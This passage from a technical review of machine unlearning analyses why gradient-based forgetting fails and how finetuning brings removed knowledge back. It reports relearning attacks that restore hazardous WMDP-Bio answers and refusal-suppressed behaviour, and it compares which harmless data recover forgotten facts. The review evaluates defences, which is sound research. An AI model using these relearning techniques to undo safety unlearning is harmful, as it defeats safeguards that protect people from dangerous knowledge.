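where both gradients are taken at θ*, the matrices P_r and P_f rescale them, and ξ is random noise with mean zero. Suppose the model interpolates the data, meaning that its output equals the correct answer on every training example, and suppose each example's loss is lowest when this happens. Then both gradients are zero and the update returns θ* + ξ. It has only added noise to the original model.

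Interpolation is a strong assumption for language models. Cross-entropy never reaches its minimum at finite logits, and ordinary text allows several continuations of the same passage, so the ascent gradient may be small at first but is not zero. The theorem also doesn't cover training towards a refusal, because the original model is not at a minimum of that loss. The point about the retain loss holds whichever forget loss one uses.

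Block and colleagues propose choosing the simplest model that fits the retain data, for example the one with the smallest parameters. In the two-parameter example this is θ = 2 and φ = 0, the same as the retrained reference. Their algorithm shrinks the parameters in directions that leave the outputs on retained examples unchanged to first order, and alternates this with ordinary training on those examples. They tested it on a small network that was trained on a sine curve plus some corrupted points and then had to forget the corrupted points. After 1,000 epochs the largest error against the sine curve was 0.84 (the median of 20 trials), compared with 1.58 for training on the retain data alone and 2.29 for a mixture of ascent and descent.

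### When training leaves the original optimum

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* analyzes whether the original optimum is stable when each step descends on retain examples and ascends on forget examples. The optimum is stable if a slightly displaced model returns to it. The analysis places the optimum at w = 0 and again makes the interpolation assumption that each example's gradient is zero there. Near the optimum, example i then has gradient H_i w, where H_i is the Hessian of its loss.

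With a share α of the weight on ascent, one step multiplies the parameters by a matrix:

w_{k+1} = J_k w_k, with J_k = I − η(1 − α)H_R + ηαH_F

Here H_R and H_F are the average Hessians of the retain and forget examples in the current batch. Along a single direction with curvatures h_r and h_f, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − η[(1 − α)h_r − αh_f]. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.3, this multiplier is 0.96 if both curvatures are 1, and less than 2% of the distance is left after 100 steps. If h_f is 3 instead, the multiplier is 1.02 and the distance grows about sevenfold in 100 steps.

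Batches differ, so the multiplier varies from step to step, and this noise can destabilise an optimum that is stable on average. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. Its mean is 0.95, but the mean of its square is about 1.1, so the expected squared distance from the optimum grows by about a tenth at every step. The theorems use this expected squared distance, which can be misleading about individual runs. In this example, the distance still shrinks in a typical run because 0.5 × 1.4 is 0.7, but a few runs with many large multipliers dominate the average.

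How much the noise matters depends on coherence, the extent to which the losses of different examples curve in the same directions. The paper forms a weighted average of the Hessians for every pair of one retain and one forget example, then measures how well these pairs align. The coherence σ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of alignments, divided by the largest curvature of any single pair. When σ is high, descent on the retain examples tends to undo ascent on the forget examples. If D is the average of the mixed Hessians, the expected squared distance grows without limit when

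λ_max(D) ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r √(n_f/B − 1)]),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two datasets, and B is the batch size. Greater coherence raises the threshold. So do larger batches, because they reduce the noise. A companion theorem gives a threshold below which some set of Hessians makes the process return to the optimum, though it doesn't guarantee this for any particular model. In simulations with 50 examples in each set, the two thresholds closely followed the observed boundary, especially for batches of at least ten.

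Unlearning fails if the original optimum is stable, and the model moves away from that optimum if it is unstable. The theory doesn't establish whether the model then settles at a new optimum, because its quadratic approximation around the original optimum includes no others.

The paper finds that memorised data are easier to unlearn. When a model fits the random peculiarities of individual examples, the losses on those examples curve in nearly unrelated directions and coherence is low. The theorem offered for this is weaker than it sounds, because it divides an upper bound on one quantity by an upper bound on another, which doesn't bound their ratio. Even the resulting estimates differ by at most a factor of two between pure noise and pure signal.

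The experiments are better evidence. A ResNet-18 image classifier first fitted all its training images, with random noise added to force more memorisation, and then unlearned a tenth of them. After 200 steps the average forget loss was 0.07 with noise variance 0.1, 0.16 with variance 0.3 and 0.63 with variance 0.5. By step 450 it was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6, although the first two losses overlapped heavily across runs. Those two were still rising, so their models had left the old optimum without reaching a new one.

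It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Computing a Hessian for every example is impractical at their size, and the paper acknowledges that memorising long passages word for word may work differently from fitting noise. A refusal loss also has a nonzero gradient at the original optimum, so it moves the model away from that optimum whether or not it is stable under ascent and descent.

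### Where training ends up

Leaving the original optimum can take a model further from the retrained reference. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows this with a simple classifier for which the point where training converges can be calculated exactly. In the simplest case, the classifier has one weight w, all examples are alike, and the loss is e^(−w) plus a small penalty on the weight, such as 0.05w². If the forget examples are a random part of the data, the original and retrained models both satisfy e^(−w) = 0.1w, which gives w ≈ 1.75. Gradient difference with equal weights cancels the two data terms and leaves only the penalty, which is lowest at w = 0, so unlearning starts at the retrained reference and converges to a model that has learned nothing.

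A second example ends at a local minimum that is new but wrong. It has 14 points in four clusters along a line:

| Position | Points | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | negative |
| 1 | 4 | positive |
| 3 | 1 | negative |
| 4 | 4 | positive |

The original classifier gets everything right except the lone point at 3. The forget request covers two of the four points at 4. Retraining without them gives the same solution, with 11 of the 12 remaining points correct. With ascent on the forgotten points and descent on the retained ones, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at 4, so that cluster disappears from the objective. The best solution is now to fit the point at 3 and misclassify the cluster at 4, which leaves 10 of the 12 retained points correct. Finetuning on the retain data afterwards doesn't change this solution, because it is also a local minimum of the retain loss.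 The resulting model satisfies the second premise and resists some later training, but it is worse than the retrained one.

The model that unlearning produces can also depend on the order in which the original model learned its data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use gradients from the forget set only. Retrain equivalence means that the unlearned model's predictions match the retrained reference's to within a chosen tolerance.

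Their theorem considers two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The second stage of training penalises movement away from the result of the first, so the order leaves a trace in the parameters. Both models then unlearn the same k examples, with inputs X and answers y, by gradient ascent on the squared error:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ_t − y)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's removes y. The difference Δ between their parameters follows

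Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ_0, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Any difference between the two models along the forget inputs grows exponentially, while differences in unrelated directions don't change. If M has the value 0.05 in some direction, the gap there grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. Eventually the models differ so much that they can't both be close to the same retrained reference.

Gradient ascent causes the exponential growth. Training both models towards the same fixed outputs on the forget inputs would replace I + M with I − M, so with a small learning rate the weight differences along those inputs would shrink to zero. Differences in other directions would remain, so a convergent loss could make the two models agree on the forget set and still leave them with different weights.

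Yu and colleagues finetuned five language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They kept the other three stages in the same order and put the refusal stage first, second, third or last. They then trained each model for one epoch to unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings fell for Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the original.

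| Position of the refusal stage | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage came last. Side effects also varied with the order of the stages, and in the two largest models the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points.

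In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also removes another. They taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two wordings of a harmful answer for each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one wording. Both wordings became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first.

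Differences between orders persisted across learning rates and schedules. They also persisted across four random seeds, though Yu and colleagues repeated the runs on only one model. The main runs stopped after one epoch, so they show that models diverge during training, but less clearly that they would settle at different optima. Adding a retain loss might also reduce the differences, as neither the theorem nor the experiments include one.

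### Checking that a run has settled

The most direct way to check whether training has reached an optimum is to measure the gradient of the full objective, averaged over all the forget and retain data. Recording its two terms, ∇L_f and λ∇L_r, separately helps to explain why their sum is small. If both are large, they are cancelling. If both are small, the model may be near a minimum of each loss, or in a flat region of a saturating loss, far from any minimum. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian would help to show whether the point is a local optimum.

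In practice, gradients may never become small. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that gradients hardly shrank while the language model GPT-2 kept improving, and that they grew in training on ImageNet, a large image dataset. One possible reason is that the minima are too sharp. Plain gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because its steps overshoot. The loss can still fall over the long run, as *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes.

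A flat loss curve doesn't show that training has reached an optimum either. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that the weights of networks whose loss seemed to have converged were still moving long distances through flat regions. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, cite evidence that weights often oscillate indefinitely when networks are trained on random batches. It therefore helps to measure the distance between successive checkpoints at a constant learning rate, since the weights in any run stop moving when the rate falls to zero. Steady movement in one direction means the weights have not settled, while fluctuation around a fixed average is probably as close to settling as batch training gets.

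The last check is to train for much longer and see whether behaviour changes. In the sine-curve experiment of Block and colleagues, the mixture of ascent and descent had an error of 1.81 after 100 epochs and 2.29 after 1,000, so stopping at 100 would have made the method look better than its eventual result. With pure ascent, the error rose from 28 to 1,700. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that ascent methods have no clear stopping rule. On an image benchmark, most of their runs either barely changed the original model or damaged it, and the few apparent successes depended on choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results.

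Published unlearning runs rarely report all three checks. *Stable Forgetting* comes fairly close, but its gradient norms stayed well above zero. Yin and colleagues argue that more epochs would not change the answer margins of their fourteen unlearned models, because those margins are a property of the point where training settles. This follows only if the models had reached such a point and would stay there. The gradient norms they report come from a short additional training run meant to make unlearning more robust, and cover only the term added in that run. Yin and colleagues also measure the log-odds of the forgotten answers directly in the finished models, and that evidence holds whether or not training had converged.

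## Why a minimum of one loss need not hold under another

The third premise, that a model at a local optimum is stable against small disturbances, holds only under the loss the model minimises. Later finetuning replaces that loss, so it is not such a disturbance, contrary to the fourth premise. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) formulates unlearning and relearning as separate problems, and the second takes only its starting point from the first.

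A one-parameter example shows what can go wrong. Let the retain loss be ½θ², the forget loss ½(θ − 4)² and λ = 1, with the original model at θ = 0. The combined gradient is 2θ − 4, so unlearning converges to θ = 2. The second derivative is 2, so this is a strict minimum. It is also stable as long as unlearning continues. If something pushes the model to θ = 2.5, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining displacement, leaving about a tenth after ten steps.

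Suppose we now drop the forget loss and train on the retain loss alone, at the same learning rate. Each step multiplies θ by 0.9, and after ten steps the model is at 0.70, most of the way back to the original. The training loss never has to rise along the way, because the model started at a minimum of the sum of the two losses, and we are no longer training on that sum.

A company that runs a finetuning service could keep the model closer to the unlearning minimum by adding the unlearning objective to every customer's loss. If the customer's loss is ½θ², θ then settles at 1.33 instead of 0. But someone finetuning their own copy of the weights has no reason to add this objective.

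### When the two gradients cancel

At a resting point ∇L_f = −λ∇L_r, so one step of training on the retain loss alone changes the parameters by

−η∇L_r = η∇L_f/λ.

This step points uphill on the forget loss, which rises to first order by

η‖∇L_f‖²/λ.

In the example, the forget gradient at θ = 2 is −2, so the formula gives a rise of 0.4. The actual rise is 0.42, from 2 to 2.42.

The result follows from the definition of a resting point, though no paper seems to state it this way. Chen and colleagues give a more general formula that holds at any point: a small step on a retain example changes the ordinary training loss on a forget example by about −η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Where gradient difference has converged with nonzero gradients, the first step of retain training is therefore identical to a step of finetuning on the forget set, with the learning rate divided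 by λ. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, along any direction within a weight matrix where the two gradients conflict, a small update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

This could explain why training on retain data can bring back answers that the data doesn't contain. This happens in some image classifiers, and Singh and colleagues tested for it with JensUn. But the formula gives only the direction and initial speed of the pull. How far the model moves depends on where the retain loss has its minimum.

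Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work this out for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With the penalty included, the retain loss has a single minimum, which is the retrained reference. Suppose the reference has error e on the only forget example. By their formulas, a model unlearned with gradient difference has error e/(1 − a) on that example, where a grows with the weight on ascent and with how distinctive the example is, given the retain data. If a = 0.5 and the ascent and descent terms have equal weight, the original model's error is e/1.5 and the unlearned model's is 2e. Training on the retain data alone then lowers the error from 2e to e and no further, which corrects an overshoot without recovering anything that the reference lacks.

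The one-parameter example can't show this difference, because its retrained reference is also at θ = 0. Training on retain data can restore a fact that the data don't imply only if the model still stores that fact. Suppose a second parameter φ stores an author's name, and the model gives the name only if φ is intact and θ is near 0. Unlearning that moves θ to 2 but leaves φ unchanged suppresses the name. Training on retain data then moves θ back, and the model gives the name again. In a retrained reference, φ would not store the name, so the same training would not restore it.

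One way to avoid such resting points is to forget without changing the parameters that retained behaviour depends on. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, compare the signs of the forget and retain gradients for each parameter. They use only the retain gradient where the signs differ and only the forget gradient elsewhere. Wherever the two gradients cancel, their signs differ, so this method would move away from the resting point. In the one-parameter example, the parameter would stay near 0 and almost nothing would be forgotten, but a large model has other parameters that can change to produce forgetting.

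On WMDP-Bio, adding this rule to SimNPO with a retain loss raised accuracy on the general exam MMLU from 26.7% to 57.4%, close to the original model's 59.8%. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 28.2% with the rule and 26.1% without it. Only a relearning test could show whether training on retain data would still bring the hazardous knowledge back.

### When both gradients vanish

If the retain loss does not depend on θ, unlearning stops at θ = 4, where both gradients are zero, and retain training then leaves the model there. This case is the most favorable to the convergence argument. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a method that trains on random labels for the forget set. Further training on the full retain set does not remove the changes along the directions of the forget examples. The paper treats this as a defect because those changes also affect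 retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones.

The protection covers only the retain loss. Suppose someone finetunes on data whose loss is ½θ², such as the forgotten data. At a learning rate of 0.1, bringing θ below 0.5 takes 20 steps from 4 and 14 steps from 2. The six extra steps come entirely from the greater distance, so a model at 4 would need 20 steps even if 4 were not a minimum of any loss. Making the forget loss a hundred times steeper, at 50(θ − 4)², would not change this number, because the finetuning does not use the forget loss.

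Even with harmless data, the finetuning loss is rarely exactly the retain loss used in unlearning. A gradient that averages to zero over one retain set can be far from zero on another dataset, or on a single batch.

### Saturation works in one direction

The forget gradient can also vanish because the forget loss has saturated. The simplest saturating loss is the probability p of the correct token. Its gradient with respect to that token's logit is p(1 − p). For the ordinary training loss, −ln p, the gradient is −(1 − p).

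| Probability of the correct token | Push down from the forget loss | Push up from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

At a probability of 0.001, the forget loss is almost flat, while the gradient of the ordinary loss is close to its maximum. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the logits as parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, minimising p takes about 5,000 steps to lower the probability from 0.1 to 0.001. Ordinary training on the token reverses this in about 24 steps. Gradient ascent on the ordinary loss would also have lowered the probability in about 24 steps, so the imbalance comes from the saturation of the forget loss.

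This affects how to model an attacker. Fan and colleagues allow the relearning loss to be the ordinary finetuning loss or the negative of the forget loss, and they derive their defence from the second. If the forget loss saturates, reversing it gives a push of about 0.001 at p = 0.001, which would make relearning look about a thousand times weaker than ordinary finetuning. But in their own demonstration, a model unlearned with NPO went back to giving harmful answers on WMDP-Bio after one pass through only 20 to 60 forget examples.

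A large gradient on a logit doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model, because training changes parameters and not logits. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) for how one step of training on example x changes the log-probabilities on another example x′. To first order, the change is −η times the product of three factors:

- how the log-probabilities on x′ respond to the logits on x′;
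- a kernel, which measures how far the logits on x and x′ depend on the same parameters in the same way;
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on x.

In ordinary finetuning, the last factor is the model's prediction minus the target, so the figure of 0.999 applies directly only when the finetuning data contain the forgotten token in its original context. With benign data, the logit gradient comes from other text, and the kernel determines how much it affects the forgotten answer. Hu and colleagues similarly found, in a simplified setting, that finetuning on one of two keywords recovered both more easily when the two were more strongly correlated in the data.

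Recovery can also be well advanced before the probability of the suppressed behaviour rises noticeably. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how finetuning changes the probability that a model behaves in a given way. The change contains a factor π(1 − π), where π is the current probability of that behaviour, so a strongly suppressed behaviour returns slowly at first. In the two-token example, the probability is only about 0.01 after 12 of the 24 steps, although the log-odds have covered half the distance.

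### Finetuning as a random disturbance

The fourth premise is most plausible for a short finetuning run on unrelated data, which might move the parameters in a direction unconnected to the forgotten content. In a model with n parameters, a random move of length r changes the forget loss L_f by about r‖∇L_f‖/√n, to first order. For a billion parameters, this is about 30,000 times smaller than the change from a move of the same length along the gradient.

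*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a second-order version of this for safety training. If the model starts at an optimum for safe behaviour, a random step of length r raises the loss on that behaviour by an expected r²/2 times the average curvature. When only a few directions are sharply curved, the average over billions of parameters is tiny.

Some experiments with undirected disturbances are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to reduce the forget accuracy of Yi-6B, an open language model, from 78.9% to zero. Rounding the weights to 4 bits afterwards did not restore any of that accuracy. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises work on safety training in which models stayed safe under random changes to their weights within a certain region, while finetuning on harmful data moved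 them out of it. Finetuning on a mixture of harmful and safe data could keep them inside.

This protection comes mainly from the number of parameters. It applies even where the forget and retain gradients cancel, because a random move is almost perpendicular to both. It therefore gives little support to the convergence argument, and none if finetuning is not random.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests this directly in networks trained on logical clauses. The experimenters erased one clause, finetuned on unrelated clauses and saw the erased one return. They then measured what fraction of the weight changes during finetuning ran parallel to the changes during erasure. The fraction was consistently close to 1, which random drift does not explain well.

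Language models under safety training also show that direction matters. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safe behaviour, while changing a random 3% did almost nothing. They also show that a path which starts out harmless need not stay that way. If g is the gradient of the finetuning loss at the start and H its Hessian there, the parameters after a short time t have moved by approximately

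−tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term may have no component in any sensitive direction even when the second does. Under conditions that include this kind of curvature, the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴, and it grows as t² when the gradient has a sizeable component in a sensitive direction from the start. Both results assume that the model begins at an optimum for the behaviour in question, which corresponds to a zero forget gradient. If the forget and retain gradients cancel but are not zero, retain training raises the forget loss in proportion to t.

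In the one-parameter example, one finetuning step on ½θ² from θ = 4 raises the forget loss by 0.08 and two steps raise it by 0.29, whereas a single step from θ = 2 raises it by 0.42. A zero forget gradient therefore delays the rise in forget loss somewhat, but this is a weak guarantee when the loss saturates. If the forget loss is the probability p itself, it rises by only 0.009 as p goes from 0.001 to 0.01, although the log-odds rise by 2.3.

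Conflicting gradients are probably not the only cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that finetuning examples whose gradients conflict with safety are sufficient but not necessary for a model to lose safe behaviour. Springer and colleagues' measure of overlap with sensitive directions separated most dangerous datasets from safe ones in full finetuning, but worked less well with LoRA.

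### Which harmless data bring answers back

If harmless finetuning acted like a random disturbance, the choice of harmless dataset should matter little. The benchmark study *BLUR* (2025) found that topic matters, and Yoon and colleagues found that sentence form matters more. Their TOFU experiment allows a fairly direct test.

They made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of the invented authors, and the test questions asked for those authors' full names. The first finetuning set contained the other questions about the same authors, such as those about their birthplaces, genres and awards. The second asked for the full names of authors in the retain set. The second set was closer to the test questions, with a similarity of 0.45 against 0.23 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the number of character edits needed to turn one text into another. Both finetuning runs lasted up to 47 steps. The table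 gives the share of forgotten names that the model recovered in one comparison.

| Finetuning steps | Other questions about the forgotten authors | Name questions about retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.7 |

With ten forgotten authors, a difference of 0.1 probably represents a single name, so the small decline after 23 steps means little. The difference between the columns is much too large to explain that way. A retrained reference recovered no names from either set, so the unlearned model must still have stored the names it recovered.

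The finetuning questions that failed to restore the names often contain them. A typical one asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer repeats his name. The model can probably copy the name from the question, so this finetuning gives it little training in recalling the name from a date of birth.

The gradients fit the first-order account. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, the gradient on the test questions was closer in direction to the gradient on the retained authors' name questions than to the gradient on the other set. SCRUB comes closest to balancing the retain and forget gradients because it alternates between retain and forget steps. It suppressed the names earliest, and finetuning on the retained authors' names restored them completely.

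Gradients cancelling at a stationary point can't be the whole explanation, though, because the names also returned after gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss, which have no opposing gradients to balance. In these methods, as in SCRUB, forgetting damages something the model also needs to answer questions about the retained authors, so training on those questions repairs it.

Unlearning appears to have mainly suppressed the stock opening of the answer. During unlearning, the loss on phrases like "The full name of the author is" rose faster than the loss on the names themselves. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. This closely resembles the two-parameter example, with the opening as θ and the name as φ. Relearning on name questions about other authors restores the opening, and the model can then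 still produce the name.

Yoon and colleagues then reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, which reduced their similarity to the retained authors' name questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Given the opening, the model now produced the name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps, and never at later checkpoints. After 50 unlearning steps, finetuning on the retained authors' names recovered nothing. Answers about retained authors also degraded less, with a word-overlap score of 0.41 instead of 0.10. This relearning test used gradient ascent as the unlearning loss for both sets of questions. Gradient ascent has no minimum on either set, so convergence can't explain the improvement.

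A lower bound on the loss didn't help in their experiments either. Training the model to answer "I don't know", which has a bounded loss, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did. But finetuning on the retained authors' names then restored nearly all the suppressed names within a few steps, while models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less.

Two further experiments used knowledge from the model's original training. After unlearning Harry Potter trivia, Llama-2-7B regained little from passages that answered five of the ten test questions, but questions of the same form about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes sometimes brought its scores back to their original level. Another language model graded these answers, so some of the gain may be a restored ability to answer in proper sentences.

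In the other experiment, the researchers unlearned biomedical articles, then finetuned the model on sentences from one of them with the key terms replaced by words such as "kayaks" and "caryatids". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. Finetuning on nonsense in the form of the test questions had a weaker effect, so resemblance to the forgotten text mattered more than resemblance to the test.

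Character-level similarity is still a crude predictor. On the Harry Potter benchmark, filler text with a similarity of only 0.18 restored answers, while on TOFU the questions about the forgotten authors had a similarity of 0.23 and restored none. Gradient direction is closer to what the first-order formula requires, but measuring it at the start of finetuning predicts only the first steps.

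## What experiments on converged models show

Training a model to a minimum of one loss guarantees nothing about how it behaves under another, but such a model might still resist relearning in practice. The two most relevant sets of experiments support opposite conclusions. When Singh and colleagues doubled the length of unlearning with their bounded loss, JensUn, recovery almost disappeared. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen methods, including JensUn, found all of them easy to reverse, and argued that longer training would not change this. Neither group measured the gradient of the full objective in its finished models, so "converged" here means at most that the loss had levelled off.

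### Removing real facts with JensUn

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from LPF, the dataset of real historical facts. Singh and colleagues drafted its questions with language models and checked the answers to the forget questions by hand. They wanted facts that a model has learned but that aren't ubiquitous in its training data. Their main test model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave the answer tokens an average log-probability of −1.78 (a typical token probability of about 17%), compared with −0.52 (about 59%) for questions about celebrities.

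The retain questions are about events similar to those in the forget questions. For example, the Apollo 11 landing is matched with the Challenger disaster, and Pompeii with Krakatoa. The prompt used to generate the retain questions also specified a style similar to that of the forget questions. Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence form helps relearning, so the retain set is a fairly demanding test.

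The scoring is also strict, because a question counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording. Each forget question has 15 rewordings, and the model answers each one twice, once with no other questions in the prompt and once after three retain questions with their answers. This rule raised the original model's measured accuracy by 31 percentage points, to 76%, and one unlearned model's by 43 points.

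Even this scoring can miss knowledge that the model still has. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Singh, tested JensUn with a broader range of questions. Before any relearning, the unlearned model still answered 24% of the questions on each of two topics, the Challenger disaster and the Salem trials. An accuracy of 0% on LPF therefore means that the model fails on rewordings of the listed questions, but it may still know other things about the topic.

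### Doubling the length of unlearning

To test relearning, Singh and colleagues finetuned each unlearned model for 600 steps of 16 examples. They used either 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions (48 passes) or the 400 retain questions in the training set (24 passes). They chose the number of steps to make recovery as strong as possible and ignored any damage to the model.

The table gives worst-case accuracy on the forget questions, in percent. The RMU method alters the model's internal representations of the forget text.

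| Method | Unlearning steps | Before relearning | After unrelated questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL to a refusal | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL to a refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

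The other three methods gained almost nothing from the longer run. JensUn already resisted the unrelated questions after 200 steps, so the extra steps helped only against the retain questions, where recovery fell from 23% to 3%. With 100 forget questions, a difference of 20 percentage points is much too large to come from the choice of questions. The difference could still vary between training runs, and Singh and colleagues give no error bars.

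JensUn's resistance to relearning doesn't come from damage to the model's general abilities. When its general responses were compared with the original model's, it scored 0.48 after 200 steps and 0.53 after 400, where 0.5 means equal quality. Gradient difference scored 0.22 and 0.15, and KL scored 0.36 and 0.38.

Damage to the other models may help explain their recovery. Gradient difference and KL often produced models that repeated single tokens. Finetuning on almost any well-formed questions and answers would repair that, and facts still stored in the parameters could then reappear. RMU doesn't fit this explanation well, because its responses were about as poor as KL's but it recovered much less.

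The gradient-difference result also suggests that opposing gradients at a resting point are not the main cause of recovery. The method's retain loss is cross-entropy on the correct retain answers, the same loss used when finetuning on retain questions. If opposing gradients were the main cause, finetuning on retain questions should restore far more than finetuning on unrelated questions. The difference was only two points after 200 steps and five after 400.

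### The same refusal with different results

The comparison between KL and JensUn is the most informative, because both train the model to answer "No idea" with probability 1. After 400 unlearning steps and finetuning on the retain questions, the KL model answered 51% of the forget questions and the JensUn model answered 3%. Having a minimum cannot by itself explain this gap, because neither forget loss reaches its lower bound at finite logits.

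The two runs differed in more than the forget loss, however.

| | Gradient difference | KL to a refusal | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain loss | Cross-entropy on the correct answers | KL from the original model's outputs | Jensen–Shannon from the original model's outputs |
| Forget weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Retain weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 0.00001 |

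The learning rate is probably the most important of these differences, because all the runs used AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate. If the schedules had the same shape, the learning rates over 400 steps of KL add up to only 0.6 times the total over 200 steps of JensUn. The KL run may therefore have moved the model less than the JensUn run.

Raising the learning rate for KL would probably damage the model. In an earlier search, a rate of 0.000001 left 66% of the facts in place. A rate of 0.000003 left 1%, but accuracy on the retain questions fell from 53% to 22%. JensUn works at a higher rate, plausibly because its gradient is small at the start, when KL's gradient is largest.

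Gradient difference used the same learning rate as JensUn and recovered the most, so the learning rate alone can't explain JensUn's resistance. But gradient difference also has no refusal target, and its retain loss teaches new answers, while JensUn's preserves the original model's outputs. Because the experiment compares complete methods, it doesn't show which component produced the resistance.

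### Finetuning on part of the forget set

Singh and colleagues also gave the attacker some of the forget questions. In one test, they finetuned a JensUn model on two of the five topics and asked about the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 remaining questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The topics are largely unrelated, so this test is closer to finetuning on other history questions than to revealing part of a secret.

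A stricter test stayed within the Salem trials, where the unlearned model initially answered none of the 20 questions. After 1,000 steps on some of the questions, it answered the following numbers of the rest:

| Questions used for finetuning | Other questions answered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 18 |
| 5 | 1 of 15 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 |

These results are encouraging, but the samples are tiny. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate runs from almost 0% to about 45%. The published tests also apply this attack only to JensUn, so it is unclear whether JensUn did unusually well or the Salem facts are just hard to infer from one another.

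Rounding the weights of the 400-step JensUn model to 8 or 4 bits restored none of the forgotten answers, though rounding is a milder test than finetuning.

### Fourteen methods that stop above the reference

Yin and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, where a retrained reference is available. They measured the answer margin between the correct token and its strongest competitor. Even the reference confidently predicts many tokens in a full answer, such as those in a stock opening, so they measured the margin only at the position in each answer where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and averaged over the forget set.

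They then subtract the reference's average margin:

Δ = m(unlearned model) − m(retrained reference)

A positive Δ means the unlearned model still favours the correct token more than a model that never saw the data does. Yin and colleagues call this pattern the margin cliff.

They measured it for fourteen methods, each on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 cases. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, where the gap was about −0.5 and the model had lost much of its general ability. On the smallest model, the unlearned models' margins ranged from −2.3 to −0.1, compared with −4.0 for the reference. So at the uncertain positions, the correct token was typically 1.2 to 10 times less probable than its strongest competitor.

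The attack with 20 forget examples trained a low-rank adapter for 20 steps. Recovery was measured by ROUGE-L, which reflects how many words two texts share in the same order, and averaged 0.41 after the attack. Seven variants of NPO meant to be more robust, including a sharpness-aware one, also averaged 0.41, worse than plain NPO's 0.35.

The pattern was weaker on MUSE-News, the news part of the MUSE benchmark, where eleven of thirteen unlearned models had margins within 1.1 of the reference's. The attack recovered almost nothing, with average ROUGE-L rising from 0.047 to 0.053. This fits the idea that models near the reference's margin are hard to restore, but it also means that unlearning methods do not always stop well above that margin.

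### A theorem that depends on a floor

Yin and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the positive gap. Suppose the correct token has probability p. All the other tokens together have probability 1 − p, so the strongest competitor cannot have more than that. The margin is therefore at least the log-odds of the correct token:

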